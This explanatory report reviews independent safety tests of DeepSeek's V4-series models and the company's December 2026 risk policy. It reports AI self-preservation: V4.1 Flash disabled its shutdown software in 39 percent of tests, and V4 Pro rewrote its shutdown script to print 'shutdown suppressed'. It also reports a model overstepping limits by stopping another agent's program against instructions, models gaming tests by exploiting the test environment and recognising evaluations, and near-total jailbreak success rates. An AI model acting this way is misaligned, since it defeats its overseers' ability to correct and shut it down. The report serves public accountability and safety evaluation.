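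The jailbreak that worked every time on V4-Pro was written for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and shared on social media. It needed no changes to work on the new model. This is stronger evidence about DeepSeek's testing than the success rate. As with the old jailbreaks that worked on R1, either DeepSeek's testers missed this one or the company released the model anyway.

The result also casts doubt on how much protection DeepSeek's hosted service gives. In *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that R1 with its risk control system gave unsafe answers to 4.3 percent of jailbreak prompts. FAR.AI attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API and almost always succeeded. The API may not have had the same filter as the system in the *Nature* tests, or the filter may have missed these jailbreaks.

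V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken. A compliant answer from V4-Pro could therefore be more dangerous than one from R1, even if both models complied equally often.

CAISI used V4 Pro as a comparison in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It ran the weights of the Chinese models without extra filters and sent each model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak, and CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

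Z.ai also signed the pledge and publishes its models' weights, so its result makes it harder to see weak refusals as an unavoidable consequence of doing so. However, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash

The next test mostly examined how a model behaves as an agent. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun used the public API and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The report does not give the number of trials in each evaluation.

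Fangcun tested between 4 and 25 October. Any tests before the 17th presumably involved the older V4 models it used for comparison, so it assessed V4.1 Flash after release. V4.1 Flash did better than the older models in scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

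In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. The Fangcun researchers concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job" could still override caution.

Unlike R1's failures, V4.1 Flash's did not depend on anyone tricking the model into helping with a crime. A model that refuses every jailbreak could still disable its shutdown software. These failures are relevant to the pledge mainly because it includes a promise to study the risks of agents. They also mattered in practice because, by Fangcun's count, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release.

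### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the fullest outside test of any of its models from Concordia AI, which published it in late November 2026. The test covers V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek released on 13 August. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report on 36 evaluations. Sixteen measured the model's capabilities, thirteen its behaviour and readiness to do harm, and seven its resistance to attack. As with Fangcun, the published summary gives the number of evaluations but not the number of requests.

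#### The terms of the work

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee that they had agreed in advance and that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Cheng Yuan, who co-wrote the report, told the *South China Morning Post* that independence is "key in raising trust in evaluation results" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

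These terms are good, but some reasons for caution remain. Concordia AI offers consulting services and might hope for more work from DeepSeek or its competitors. About a week after the report came out, DeepSeek published a risk policy that refers to red lines from a framework Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the two organisations' approaches are closely connected. But a tester trying to please its client would probably have left out the finding about shutdown scripts, which made headlines.

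Concordia AI tested the model only through APIs, without access to its internals. It therefore tested the unguarded model as a user would encounter it, but did not test how the model behaves after someone retrains it to refuse less.

#### Dangerous abilities

The tests covered five areas of risk. In each, Concordia AI compared the August model with the April version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

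| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit software flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA or protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the best models about hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often, but less often than the other models |
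| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The model was behind both the best proprietary and the best open-weight models in all five areas. DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 lacked this kind of evidence. On biology, however, Le Monde Informatique notes that the researchers did not establish that the model could assist with every stage of making a biological weapon.

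#### Attacks and guardrails

The safety scores run from 0 to 100. Adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to the model's refusals, lowered them by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology.

The guardrails can't have made up the whole loss everywhere. In the area where they helped least, they restored 18.2 points, and the attacks had cost at least about 40 points in every area. That leaves a gap of at least

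$$40-18.2\approx 22\ \text{points}$$

even for people using a protected service. Concordia AI's summary does not pair the losses with the gains, so the gaps in the other areas are harder to work out.

When nobody was attacking it, the guarded model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. The August version was also substantially safer than the April one. This is the best available evidence that DeepSeek's safety work has improved, because the same team gave both versions the same tests. But the April version was easy to beat, since FAR.AI jailbroke it almost every time.

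#### Shutdown and test awareness

In tests with a script that would switch the model off, the model rewrote the script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Fangcun gave the same warning about V4.1 Flash. According to Faisal, 80 percent of the unguarded shutdown runs showed signs of this awareness. If the 40 percent figure for resisting shutdown covers the same runs, the model must have shown signs of awareness in at least half of the runs in which it resisted.

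Test awareness could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, in which case the true rate would be higher than 40 percent. Or it might treat the script as part of a puzzle and be more careful with a real one, in which case the true rate would be lower. The improvement since April is also uncertain, because the newer version may just be better at recognising familiar tests. Test awareness matters less for the jailbreak results, since a harmful answer is just as useful to a criminal even if the model thought the request was a test.

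Concordia AI also noticed that the model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. It found few exact shortcuts of this kind, but they could make a model look more capable than it is.

### Why the results do not form a trend line

Almost everything about the jailbreak tests differed, as the table shows, so their similar results are not enough to conclude that nothing changed in sixteen months. The jailbreak rates were 100 percent for R1 in Cisco's test, 94 percent for R1-0528, and 98 to 100 percent for V4-Pro.

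| Tester and date | Version | Who paid | What they tested | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | US government | Weights | Not in the announcement | Answered 94% of malicious requests with a jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | V4-Pro, April version | Not stated | Official API | Probably at least 223 attempts per jailbreak | 98–100% attack success |
| CAISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro, April version | US government | Weights | 30 cyberattack requests | Potentially less robust than GLM-5.2 |
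| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Not DeepSeek | Public API | 34 evaluations | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | APIs, with and without guardrails | 36 evaluations | Safety scores fell by about 40–65 points under attack |

The measured success rate depends heavily on which jailbreaks a study uses. FlagEval's new jailbreaks succeeded 39.6 percent of the time against R1-0528, less than half of CAISI's rate for the same model. If one study had tested R1 and the other V4, readers might have mistaken the effect of different jailbreaks for a large change in safety.

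The similar shutdown rates of 39 and 40 percent do not confirm each other, because Fangcun's 39 percent is for a different model, tested through DeepSeek's public API, while the 40 percent is for a model without guardrails. A 40-point fall in a safety score is a third kind of measure, and it cannot be converted into an attack success rate without the original scores.

Even a single organisation's results may not be comparable. CAISI warned readers not to compare scores from two of its tests of Chinese censorship, because it had added questions between them. In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI also noted that tests through DeepSeek's API might give different results from its tests of the weights, especially for safeguards.

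Comparisons within a single test, such as Concordia AI's between the April and August versions of V4 Pro, are more reliable.

### What DeepSeek published, and when

DeepSeek published technical material about its later models, but apparently no account of safety tests. Its technical report on V4 gives benchmark scores for the model's abilities, which CAISI compared with its own results. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment after examining evidence up to June 2026, by which time V4 had been released. They were looking for evidence such as a V4 safety report, so the grade suggests, but doesn't prove, that DeepSeek hadn't published one.

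DeepSeek did publish a general explanation of how its models work, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, in which it says it wants to protect users' right to know and reduce the risks of improper use. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document warns about abuse and "hallucination", or models making things up. This partly meets the pledge's commitment to inform the public of risks. But a hospital choosing between V3.2 and V4 could not use a general warning about abuse to judge how easily either model can be jailbroken.

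DeepSeek published even less about the August update. It briefly announced on its website that V4-Pro-0813 had "significantly improved agentic capabilities", then removed the note, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). The note would have been a natural place to mention that the update was substantially safer than its predecessor.

Concordia AI's report appeared about fifteen weeks after the release. The summary does not say when the tests took place, so DeepSeek may have seen some results earlier, but people who downloaded the weights in August could not have seen them. A report published in November can't show that DeepSeek tested the update before releasing it, as the pledge required. The pledge also covered the April version, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes as a preview, because anyone could already use it and the pledge has no exception for previews.

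Stan reports that Tencent, another signatory, had two outside safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. This showed that earlier testing by outsiders was practical.

DeepSeek may also have tested its models without disclosing it, as the *South China Morning Post*'s report of an unpublished frontier-risk evaluation suggests. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies keep such information confidential because the authorities are alert to AI's dangers and bad news could damage confidence in the market. That explanation looks weaker after November 2026, when a Beijing organisation published unfavourable findings about V4 Pro with funding from DeepSeek.

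### The December 2026 policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy, which would make future releases easier to check against the pledge. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each model card will have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. The teams that evaluate safety must also be independent of those that manage releases.

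DeepSeek will approve weights and hosted services separately. It will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety assessment.
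- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only with the committee's approval and written evidence of a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the risks unacceptable, a rule the pledge does not include. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the levels apply to each area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still face the strictest conditions because of its skill at hacking.

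However, the levels depend on what a model can do compared with its rivals, not on how easily someone can jailbreak it. Concordia AI placed V4 Pro 0813 behind the best open-weight models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek agreed, a similar model would be at L1, and the ethics committee would not have to approve it. Only the usual safety assessment could then stop its release over poor resistance to jailbreaks, and according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. The company has also not committed to publishing its full analyses of the most capable models, so outsiders may learn which risks it considered but not what it found.
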